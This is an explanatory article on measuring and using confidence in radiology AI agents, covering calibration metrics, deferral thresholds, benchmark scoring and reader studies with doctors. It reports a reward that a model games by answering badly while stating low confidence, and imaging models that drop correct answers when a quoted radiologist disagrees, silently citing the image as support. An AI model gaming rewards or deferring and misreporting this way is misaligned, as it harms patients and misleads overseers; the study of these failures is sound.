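$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.13$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Researchers usually sort the answers into ten groups, so in a small study some groups contain only a few cases and the result is unstable.

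The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.0025. The agent in the table has a score of 0.221. Lower is better for both measures.

For referral, it matters most whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which neither measure tests directly. The AUC can measure this too. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For this agent it is 0.65.

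An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding which cases to refer. If the same agent stated 68% confidence on every case, its ECE would be zero, because 68 of its 100 answers are right, and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.218. But its AUC would be 0.5, and a hospital relying on the agent's stated confidence could only pick cases for referral at random.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A hospital could replace this agent's three confidence levels with 80%, 60% and 50%, which would reduce the ECE on these cases to zero but leave the AUC at 0.65. The new labels would only be estimates, since 40 right answers out of 50 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 89%. Improving the ranking requires a better source of confidence, because relabelling the levels while keeping them in order cannot improve it.

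### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to measure confidence is to have the model state a percentage with its answer. Another is to ask the same question several times and calculate how often the model gives its most common answer. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 94 multiple-choice teaching cases, with 20 runs per case.

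They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs choosing an option by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, and the other 8 choose B with 90%, then A scores 48% and B scores 36%, so the answer is A with a confidence of 48%.

| Model | AUC: stated once | AUC: agreement | AUC: combined | ECE: stated once | ECE: agreement | ECE: combined |
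|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but the confidence it stated on its first run was little better than chance at ranking its correct answers above its incorrect ones. Agreement between its runs ranked them much better. For the other three models, the differences in AUC between the two measures are too small to tell from 94 cases which is better.

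The combined score had the lowest ECE for all four models, partly because it is the product of two percentages and so can never exceed either of them. Lower scores help when models are overconfident. Han and colleagues also devised the score on these same cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

Comparing repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. It is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds for one run and about 29 minutes for 20, although Han and colleagues found that ten runs were enough for stable results. An agent would also have to repeat its tool calls in each run.

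Running an agent several times to measure its confidence may not always be worth the cost. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that diagnoses hospital patients and gives one probability at the end of its work-up. On 546 admissions, this probability separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement across five runs of another method. The single work-ups cost $1.31 in total, and the repeated runs cost between $103 and $399, depending on the language model.

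Training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind several of the chest imaging agents, to two small medical question-answering models, rewarding right answers in the required format. Afterwards, one model stated close to full confidence on most answers, and the AUC of stated confidence was 0.54 and 0.51 for the two models. Agreement over eight runs still reached an AUC of 0.83 and 0.74, so it was a better guide to whether an answer was right than stated confidence was.

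Xie and colleagues then trained a small program, DualRead, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. Its AUC was about 0.95 on new questions from its training collection, but only 0.67 and 0.65 on average over six other collections. On one of the six, agreement over eight runs predicted correctness better than DualRead for one model and slightly worse for the other. DualRead also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model does not have.

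In the same study, Xie and colleagues adapted the image-swap test to confidence. They replaced each image with another patient's image that had a different correct answer, and looked at the cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one. Confidence should fall in those cases. On a scale where 0.5 means no response to the swap and 1 means confidence always fell, stated confidence scored 0.52 and 0.50, and DualRead scored 0.78 and 0.82.

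A model also assigns a probability to each word it writes, and software can use that probability as a measure of confidence. *ModaLens* (2026) used it to choose which medical image questions a model should leave unanswered. This method did better than choosing at random on one collection of questions and worse on another, which had only 186 questions.

An agent's tools supply probabilities too. A classifier may return 0.95 for pneumonia, but that number describes pneumonia on this film, and the agent's final diagnosis can still be wrong for other reasons. It also depends on how common the disease was in the data used to calibrate the classifier. Suppose half of those patients had pneumonia, and 95% was accurate for them. In a clinic where 5% have it, the odds of disease become

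$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.5/0.5} = 19 \times \frac{1}{19} = 1,$$

or one to one. The same output now means a 50% chance of pneumonia, even if the disease looks identical in both places. More elaborate statistical guarantees have a similar weakness: *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) notes that they do not automatically extend to changed patient data. Calibration measured before deployment can therefore lapse later.

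For a segmentation tool, the rule for deciding which pixels to defer matters as much as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that the best pairing of estimate and rule removed about 80% of errors by deferring a quarter of the pixels. With the same images and model, a poor pairing removed less than a third as many errors.

### How tools change an agent's confidence

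Using a tool can make an agent more confident without making it right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured this with a three-billion-parameter language model on text questions and mathematics problems, but not medical images. They compared the model without tools, with tools and instructions only, and with tools after reinforcement learning, on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

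On one set of questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without a search tool to 95% after training with one. On another set, it rose from 86% to 97%. With a tool that runs computer code, average confidence fell from about 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics problems, which was still far too high for answers that were all wrong.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident in its answer because it has searched. If this holds for imaging agents, looking up guidelines or similar past cases would be riskier than running code. A measuring program seems more like code, but it can return a precise heart width from a badly drawn outline without producing an error. A hospital can test its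 own agent by comparing the agent's confidence in wrong answers with each tool switched on and off.

Decision2Care gives an example closer to radiology. Its agent kept a wrong diagnosis with at least 70% confidence in four of the 546 admissions, each time because of a single imaging report. When the report arrived, the agent's confidence jumped from 23–47% to 72–85%. In one of these cases, which involved gallstone pancreatitis, the agent had no pancreatic enzyme result. Adding the result from the patient's record did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence to 62%, which would have sent the case for review.

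Developers can reward calibration during training, though a careless reward invites a shortcut. One that Xuan and colleagues tested gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error in the confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, and so does a right answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. On one set of questions this reward cut the ECE from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. A different reward, under which every right answer outscores every wrong one, gave an ECE of 0.30 and an accuracy of 46%. An improvement in calibration means little unless the accuracy is reported beside it.

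### Training a report writer to state its confidence

A draft report contains many claims, so its confidence has to cover more than one right or wrong answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, present ConRad, a method that trains a chest X-ray model to end its report with a confidence from 0 to 10. During training, an automated scorer called GREEN compares each draft with the radiologist's report and gives it a quality score $s$ between 0 and 1. With the confidence rescaled to $\hat{p}$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

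$$R = \lambda\,[\,s \log \hat{p} + (1-s)\log(1-\hat{p})\,],$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor. The reward is highest when $\hat{p}$ equals $s$. For a report with a quality of 0.25, stating 0.9 gives $-1.75\lambda$ and stating 0.25 gives $-0.56\lambda$. The training adjusts only the words that express confidence, so that the model does not learn to write different reports in order to match its own predictions.

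The expected calibration error fell from 0.642 to 0.106 on test images from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training data, and from 0.310 to 0.034 on images from IU-Xray, which came from a different source.

An error of 0.034 means that the model's stated confidence was close to the GREEN score, which averaged only about 0.25 on MIMIC-CXR, so it doesn't show that the reports were nearly always right. Before training, the model must have stated around 90% confidence on average for its error to be as large as it was, so much of the gain came from stating lower numbers. Some also came from better ranking, since the correlation between confidence and quality rose from 0.14 to 0.43.

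The evidence from doctors is more limited. Three raters judged every sentence in 50 reports, and a report counted as acceptable if at least two of them accepted each sentence. ConRad's confidence separated acceptable reports from the rest with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.49 before training.

A second version attaches a confidence score to each sentence, which would show a radiologist where to look, but it is less reliable. The model gave full confidence to 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the radiologists' reports supported only 64% of those 53. The reports supported 56% of the 2,106 sentences that scored at least 8, compared with 42% of all sentences. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging low-confidence sentences for review rather than deleting them, because deletion would also remove true findings.

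Before any training, the model's GREEN score fell from 0.283 to 0.257 when the prompt asked it to state its confidence. A separate program that predicted quality from the model's internal activity avoided this drop and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.121, close to ConRad's.

### What a wrong answer costs

Whether 90% confidence is enough depends on the harm a wrong answer does compared with the cost of asking a person. Suppose a referral costs one unit of a radiologist's time and a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 referrals. If the agent has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $20(1-p)$ on average, so it should answer only when

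$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.95.$$

This rule fails if the agent's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the table of 100 cases, the agent was right on only 80% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence. A wrong answer counts as 20 referrals, so accepting one of those answers counts as $20 \times 0.20 = 4$ referrals on average. Sending the case to a radiologist counts as one, so the hospital would do better to refer those cases.

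The figure of 20 is only an example, and one figure is rarely enough, because missing a collapsed lung and raising a false alarm about one do different amounts of harm. If a miss does as much harm as 100 referrals and a false alarm as much as 5, the agent should clear a patient only when the chance of disease is below 1%, flag one only when it is above 80%, and refer everyone in between.

The rule also assumes that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist is right with probability $r$, a referral has an expected loss of $1 + 20(1-r)$, and the agent should answer when $p > r - 0.05$. Datta and colleagues found that radiologists averaged 83% on the first Radiology's Last Exam, so the threshold for cases that hard would be 78%. Applying it would still require a reliable estimate of the agent's accuracy on such cases.

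Checking the threshold can take more than 100 cases. If a hospital reviews 100 answers given with 95% confidence and finds five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The expected harm from each answer is equivalent to 0.4 referrals at a 2% error rate and 2.2 referrals at 11%, so the review cannot establish whether the agent is worth using.

### RadLE 2.0 and the choice of penalty

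RadLE 2.0, the 200-case successor to Radiology's Last Exam, penalizes overconfidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring used in summer 2026. A reader either gives a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". With high confidence, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero.

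The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 16 models, with 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Muse Spark 1.1, made by Meta, led a third index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it hands over the uncertain ones. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. The open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

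These results show that answering accurately and deciding when to decline are different skills. They do not show which model would do the least harm in a clinic, because the score penalizes a wrong answer exactly as much as it rewards a right one. At full confidence, the expected score is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%, so a model can gain points by answering cases that the rule above would send to a radiologist.

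Two hypothetical systems show how much the rankings can differ. Both take 200 cases worth ten points each and answer only with full confidence.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 140 | 68 |
| Wrong | 60 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 130 |
| Score with equal reward and penalty | 800 | 660 |
| Cost in referrals if a wrong answer costs 20 | 1,200 | 170 |

System A does better than System B on the benchmark, but using it costs six times as much as referring all 200 patients, while using System B costs slightly less than referring everyone. A hospital that wants to use a test like RadLE 2.0 should ask for the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence and apply its own costs to them.

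### An agent that can decline

*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that decides whether to label a chest X-ray or leave it to a person. The agent looks only for pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs.

1. A classifier estimates the probability of oedema. Another program measures how far the image's statistics are from those of a reference set.
2. If the probability is at least 60% and the image is not among the unusual ones, the agent may accept the label at once.
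3. Otherwise it has to check. It can rerun the classifier on slightly altered copies of the image to see whether the output is stable, or poll four classifiers and accept if at least three agree.
4. If the checks don't settle the case, a vision-language model suggests a label and the agent passes the case to a person.

A fixed program enforces the second step, so the language model that chooses the checks cannot skip it. Li and colleagues also built a version without a language model, which runs the checks in a set order. In both versions, the committee of four includes the original classifier. All four were trained on the same images, so they may make the same mistakes. The paper applies the 60% limit to the probability of oedema, so even an obviously healthy patient with a probability of 2% needs a further check.

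A risk-coverage curve shows what a system gains by declining. For a confidence threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}},$$

and moving the threshold traces the curve. The agent with three levels of confidence has a risk of 20% if it answers only its 95% cases (coverage of 50%), 27.5% if it adds the 75% cases (coverage of 80%), and 32% if it answers everything. If the confidence ranked answers at random, the curve would be roughly flat at 32%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, for which lower is better, and by the risk at a fixed coverage.

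| System | Accuracy on all cases | Area under the curve | Risk at 80% coverage | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 87.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 68.6% |
| AT-CXR, fixed order | 93.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| AT-CXR, language model | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 98.9% |

The coverage of 98.9% is weak evidence of careful deferral, because the agent's error rate on all cases was already 4.7%. A system that accurate can answer nearly everything within a 5% limit, however poor its confidence is. The risk at 80% coverage is more informative. In 1,000 images the agent would make about 47 errors, 11 among the 800 most confident answers and 36 among the other 200. The error rates are 1.4% and about 18% respectively, so low confidence does indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

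The language model contributed little. The version that used it was 1.5 points more accurate than the fixed-order version, a difference smaller than the variation between test rounds, and took 3.3 seconds per image instead of 1.5. A hospital might reasonably prefer the fixed-order version, which is also easier to test.

The test used 1,000 images, half of them with oedema. The results imply a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 97%. If both held in a clinic where 5% of patients have oedema, the share of positive labels that are right would fall from 97% to about 61%. Other imaging tests have produced much lower coverage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers for eye disease, and one method for glaucoma could answer 60.8% of cases at a risk of 5%.

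An agent can also meet a limit on average risk while answering cases it should have deferred. Suppose it answers 90 cases with a 99% chance of being right and 10 with a 60% chance. The average risk is 4.9%, which meets a 5% limit, but each of the 10 doubtful answers has an expected harm equal to that of $20 \times 0.40 = 8$ referrals. The deferral rule applies to each case separately, so a hospital should examine the answers just above the threshold as well as the average.

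### When deferring saves no work

An agent can be safe but of little use if it defers too often. In the table of 100 cases, no group of answers is right 95% of the time, so an agent with accurate confidence would refer every patient if it had to be 95% sure before answering. Strict limits can have nearly that effect in practice. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a method tested on a non-medical task, judging whether objects were present in pictures, that had to abstain on more than 80% of its claims to keep invented content below 5%.

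Referrals also take time beyond the ordinary reading, because the radiologist has to consider whatever the agent suggested. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes for a scan, and the agent's suggestion adds one minute to each referred case. If the agent answers a share $c$ of cases without review, it saves time only when

$$5c > 1 - c, \quad\text{that is, when } c > \tfrac{1}{6},$$

or about 17% of cases. If a radiologist has to read and sign every report anyway, $c$ is zero and the agent must save time in some other way, such as by shortening the writing. Declining may have side effects as well: *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

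For an agent that only advises, fewer suggestions may be better. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) points out that clinicians have to verify every suggestion, and recommends that a model offer one only when it is sufficiently confident. This limits the extra work, but the doctor still has to read the scan.

Developers can answer the objection by improving the ranking, which lets the agent answer more cases at the same threshold, or by giving the agent a narrower task with many easy cases, such as confirming that a tube is in the right place. Lowering the threshold would also raise coverage without new research, but at a threshold of 80%, the least certain answers would each do as much harm, on average, as four referrals, and that harm would fall on patients.

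## Testing the doctor and the agent together

If a radiologist reviews every case, the agent affects patients only through what the radiologist does with its answers. The accuracy of the two together is therefore what matters. It depends not on the agent's score alone but also on which cases each of them gets wrong and which of the agent's answers the radiologist accepts.

Help from an accurate system can raise a doctor's score surprisingly little. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, 11 radiologists averaged 69.8% alone and 74.3% with help from a model that scored 82.4% alone. They would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), by contrast, radiologists with six to ten years' experience outscored the model when they had its help. Their F1 score rose from 46 to 56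 out of 100, compared with 53 for the model alone. Most studies offer no such comparison because they evaluate algorithms in isolation, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes.

### What an average hides

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and an agent is right in 80. The agent's advice corrects 15 of the doctor's errors and spoils 5 right answers, so the pair scores

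$$70 + 15 - 5 = 80.$$

The score has risen by ten, but five patients are worse off than if the doctor had worked alone. If those five have cancers that the doctor now misses, and most of the 15 corrections concern harmless cysts, the advice has done more harm than good.

Agents that behave very differently can each get 80 of 100 cases right. For example, if a doctor gets 70 of those cases right, an agent could score 80 by being right on 22 of the doctor's 30 errors and wrong on 12 of the doctor's 70 right answers.

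| How the doctor uses the advice | Errors corrected | Right answers spoilt | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts some of it, as above | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Copies every answer | 22 | 12 | 80 |
| Changes only after confirming the agent's finding on the scan | 10 | 0 | 80 |

A doctor who always knew which of the two to believe would score 92.

Averaging results across doctors can also hide harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an older study of software that marks suspicious spots on scans. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling disease from health, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

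Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The same paper summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. All these scores were measured with AI suggestions, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

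### Designing a reader study

In a reader study, doctors interpret a fixed set of cases with and without assistance. In the strongest designs, the same doctors read the same cases both ways, because otherwise easier scans or better doctors can look like a benefit of the software.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) compares three experimental designs, using data from 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. In the first, each radiologist read some cases with AI and different cases without it. In the second, each read every case under every condition, in separate sessions. In the third, radiologists first read 50 cases alone and then reviewed the same cases with AI. The third design is quick, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a second look.

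When doctors read the same cases with and without the agent, a randomly chosen half start with it and the rest start without it, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. A gap between the two readings gives the doctors time to forget the cases. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used a random order and a four-week gap for pathologists reading tissue slides.

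The cases should also include enough known agent errors. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, a set of 100 gives each doctor only about five chances to reject bad advice. Researchers can add more, but the pair's average then no longer applies to a clinic where errors are rarer. They can correct for this by reporting the doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice:

$$\text{pair's accuracy} = a \times s + (1-a) \times w$$

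Here $a$ is the share of cases that the agent gets right, $s$ is the doctors' accuracy on those cases, and $w$ is their accuracy on the rest. In the worked example, the doctor ends up right in 73 of the 80 cases where the agent is right (91%) and in 7 of the 20 where it is wrong (35%). If the agent were right 95% of the time and the doctor's habits stayed the same, the doctor would be right in about 88% of all cases. But doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

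Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, combined most of these features, though their 51 readers were Hungarian secondary-school students. The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without a classifier, in random order and 28 days apart. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on 15 of them. In the assisted session, each student committed to an answer before the classifier's answer appeared.

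After seeing the advice, doctors changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. Across 2,550 answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, with about one harmful change for every three helpful ones.

The benefit was much clearer under the original answer key than under a new one. One radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 X-rays and judged 23 too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, the classifier's advice helped 61 times and did harm 40 times under the new key, a net gain of 1.5 points. The classifier had learned from the same public collection that supplied the original key, so its advice steered students towards that collection's labels, including on the ambiguous images. The new key may be no better, because the three graders often disagreed.

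A doctor who reads the same scan twice without help will sometimes give different answers, so comparing readings made a month apart counts some changes that the agent did not cause. Baltay and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking for an answer just before the advice appeared, but their method tests only a workflow in which the doctor answers first.

Some studies report the share of wrong advice that doctors followed. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) found an average of 9.8% for three junior radiologists. A precise estimate of this share requires many cases. In the worked example, the doctor loses 5 of 70 right answers, or 7%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 16%. Having more doctors read the same cases would only partly narrow this interval, because they would all see the same few wrong suggestions.

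### When a good explanation makes things worse

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published a study in *Radiology* in August 2026 that gave some doctors a good assistant and others a poor one. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest cases, which included X-ray, CT, MRI and PET images. The good assistant, GPT-5, was right in 76% of cases, and the poor one, GPT-4o, in 27%. Both explained their suggestions. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, an imaging vendor's summary, adds that the readers worked first without help and then with a randomly assigned assistant, choosing from a list of diagnoses.

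GPT-5, the good assistant, received a radiologist's written description of the images, whereas GPT-4o received the images themselves. A person had therefore done much of the visual work for GPT-5, so the 76% does not measure how well it reads scans.

The model's confidence (odds ratio 3.82) and the reader's expertise (odds ratio 2.06) were independently linked to good use of the advice. The model's confidence had less effect on experts.

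The quality of the rationale worked in both directions. Readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion when its rationale was better (odds ratio 0.79), but more likely to accept an incorrect one (1.71). An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an event, so if a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time, a ratio of 1.71 raises this to 42%:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 1.71 = 0.73, \qquad \frac{0.73}{1 + 0.73} = 42\%$$

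Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the same 30% to 19%. Readers who were more confident in their own answers also accepted fewer (0.80).

In two cases, readers could not have told from the tone of the assistant's rationale whether to trust its suggestion. In the first, a mass on the patient's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The assistant suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In the second, three of five readers first missed mucormycosis, a fungal infection. The assistant suggested it with an excellent rationale, and all five then got it right.

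The doctors always read each case without the agent first, so part of any improvement may come from seeing the case a second time. The cases came from a teaching collection, where rare diagnoses are more common than in an ordinary clinic.

The format of an explanation may matter as well as its quality. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published teaching cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image, and wrote the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the radiologists who worked alone, with 95% intervals.

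| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

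Step-by-step reasoning helped doctors most, and lists of diagnoses carried the greatest risk. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors can check the reasoning, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from considering others.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for reasoning also changed which cases it got right. When the researchers kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% alone. Reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases. The researchers note that this comparison drops the cases where the format made the most difference, and a separate analysis adjusting for the model's errors still favoured reasoning.

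The figures for wrong advice come from very few cases. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 was wrong on four when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and the patients it got wrong were not all the same across formats. The study also counted a radiologist as following wrong advice whenever the two diagnoses matched, so some radiologists may have made the same mistake without help. Still, the gap between lists and the other formats is large enough to be a reason for caution with lists.

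The Korean and American results are compatible. A doctor can catch an agent's mistake by reading its reasoning if the mistake is visible there, for example if the text describes a lesion that is not on the scan. But if every step sounds right, the reasoning makes a wrong answer more convincing.

### Showing doctors the agent's trace

Neither study tested an agent's trace, which also contains tool outputs that a radiologist can check against the scan, such as a measured heart width. The results therefore give more support to showing the scan alongside the few measurements and image regions that the answer depends on than to showing a long narrative or a list of everything the tools flagged.

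In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare answers from OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools. The 315 exam-style cases included images and came from many medical specialties. The physicians preferred the reasoning that included tool use in 84% of cases, most often because it cited a guideline or other literature. When they rejected it, the most common reason was that the agent kept calling tools without getting closer to an answer.

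The physicians often trusted wrong answers. They ranked the final answers of o3 with tools, o3 without tools and an older model by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the answer reached with tools first in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of these (32%). When they ranked the answer from o3 without tools first, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, so misplaced trust was less common with tools. The ranking exaggerates the problem, because the physicians had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong. Yan and colleagues also did not test whether physicians diagnosed better with a trace than without one.

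At least one tool-calling agent has been tested in a reader study with doctors. In *AD-CARE*, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that assesses patients for Alzheimer's disease. It calls programs that measure the brain on MRI and estimate genetic risk, then combines the results with cognitive tests and diagnostic guidelines. Two neurologists and three radiologists classified 100 patients as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's, first without the agent and then with its structured report. Accuracy rose for all five doctors, by 6 to 11 percentage points, and their median time per case fell from 59 to 23 seconds.

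The design makes these gains hard to interpret. Every doctor first read the 100 cases alone, then read the same cases with the agent later that day. They may have remembered some patients, and a second reading would probably have been faster and somewhat better even without the agent.

Going by the accuracy figures, the five doctors gave 362 right answers out of 500 alone and 408 with the agent. The net gain of 46 could come from 46 wrong answers corrected and no right ones spoilt, or from 90 corrected and 44 spoilt. In the paper's wider tests, the agent alone was right in about 79% to 80% of cases from the same patient collection, depending on its language model. The assisted doctors scored 79% to 85%. Doctors would decide faster and come close to the agent's own accuracy if they were mostly copying it, but also if the report simply put the evidence in order. Counting the answers changed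 in each direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

Other tests of this kind are smaller or have not yet been done. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), two radiologists read ten CT cases, then saw a vision-language model's full reasoning and rated its usefulness. *MammoSeek* (2026), which describes an agent for mammograms, lists a reader study as future work. Yi and colleagues report that, across systematic reviews, fewer than ten studies of agents in radiology met rigorous inclusion criteria.

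A hospital could test the trace by randomly giving doctors either the agent's answer alone or the answer with its trace. Some traces should contain a planted fault, such as a heart outline that extends into the lung. If doctors who see the trace reject more of the faulty answers without rejecting more of the sound ones, the trace works as a safeguard.

### Who answers first

The agent can show its answer before the doctor looks at the scan or after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. Showing it first can save time, but the doctor may then look only for what the agent reported. Showing it afterward keeps the doctor's opinion independent, but the doctor must read every case in full.

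The best comparison of doctor and agent comes from outside imaging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases. One group saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise after seeing the analysis. Physicians scored 75% before seeing the analysis, 82% after revising and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%.

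The three-point gap between the two workflows could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, with an interval (1.1 to 16) that excludes zero. This is some evidence for showing the AI's answer first, at least when the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

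Having the doctor answer first has an advantage for safety testing. It records the doctor's unaided answer, so testers can count how often the AI makes an answer worse, which they can't do when the AI goes first. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The AI can also anchor on the doctor's answer when it goes second, and its agreement can then give false reassurance. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it had received the doctor's answers, despite instructions to disregard them.

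Imaging agents can also defer to a wrong opinion. In the small test reported in *Source-Dependent Deference*, the strongest of four models gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the prompt quoted a radiologist who disagreed, but in only 1 of 13 when the same false finding came from a tool. The models almost never mentioned the conflict, and often cited the image as support for the new, wrong answer. The quoted text and the tool output reached the models in different ways, so the radiologist's authority may not fully explain the difference.

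The model can also depend on the doctor for its evidence. AuntMinnie describes a study in which 12 readers wrote down what they saw on 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of those descriptions. If a reader overlooks a lesion, a model that works only from the description cannot find it.

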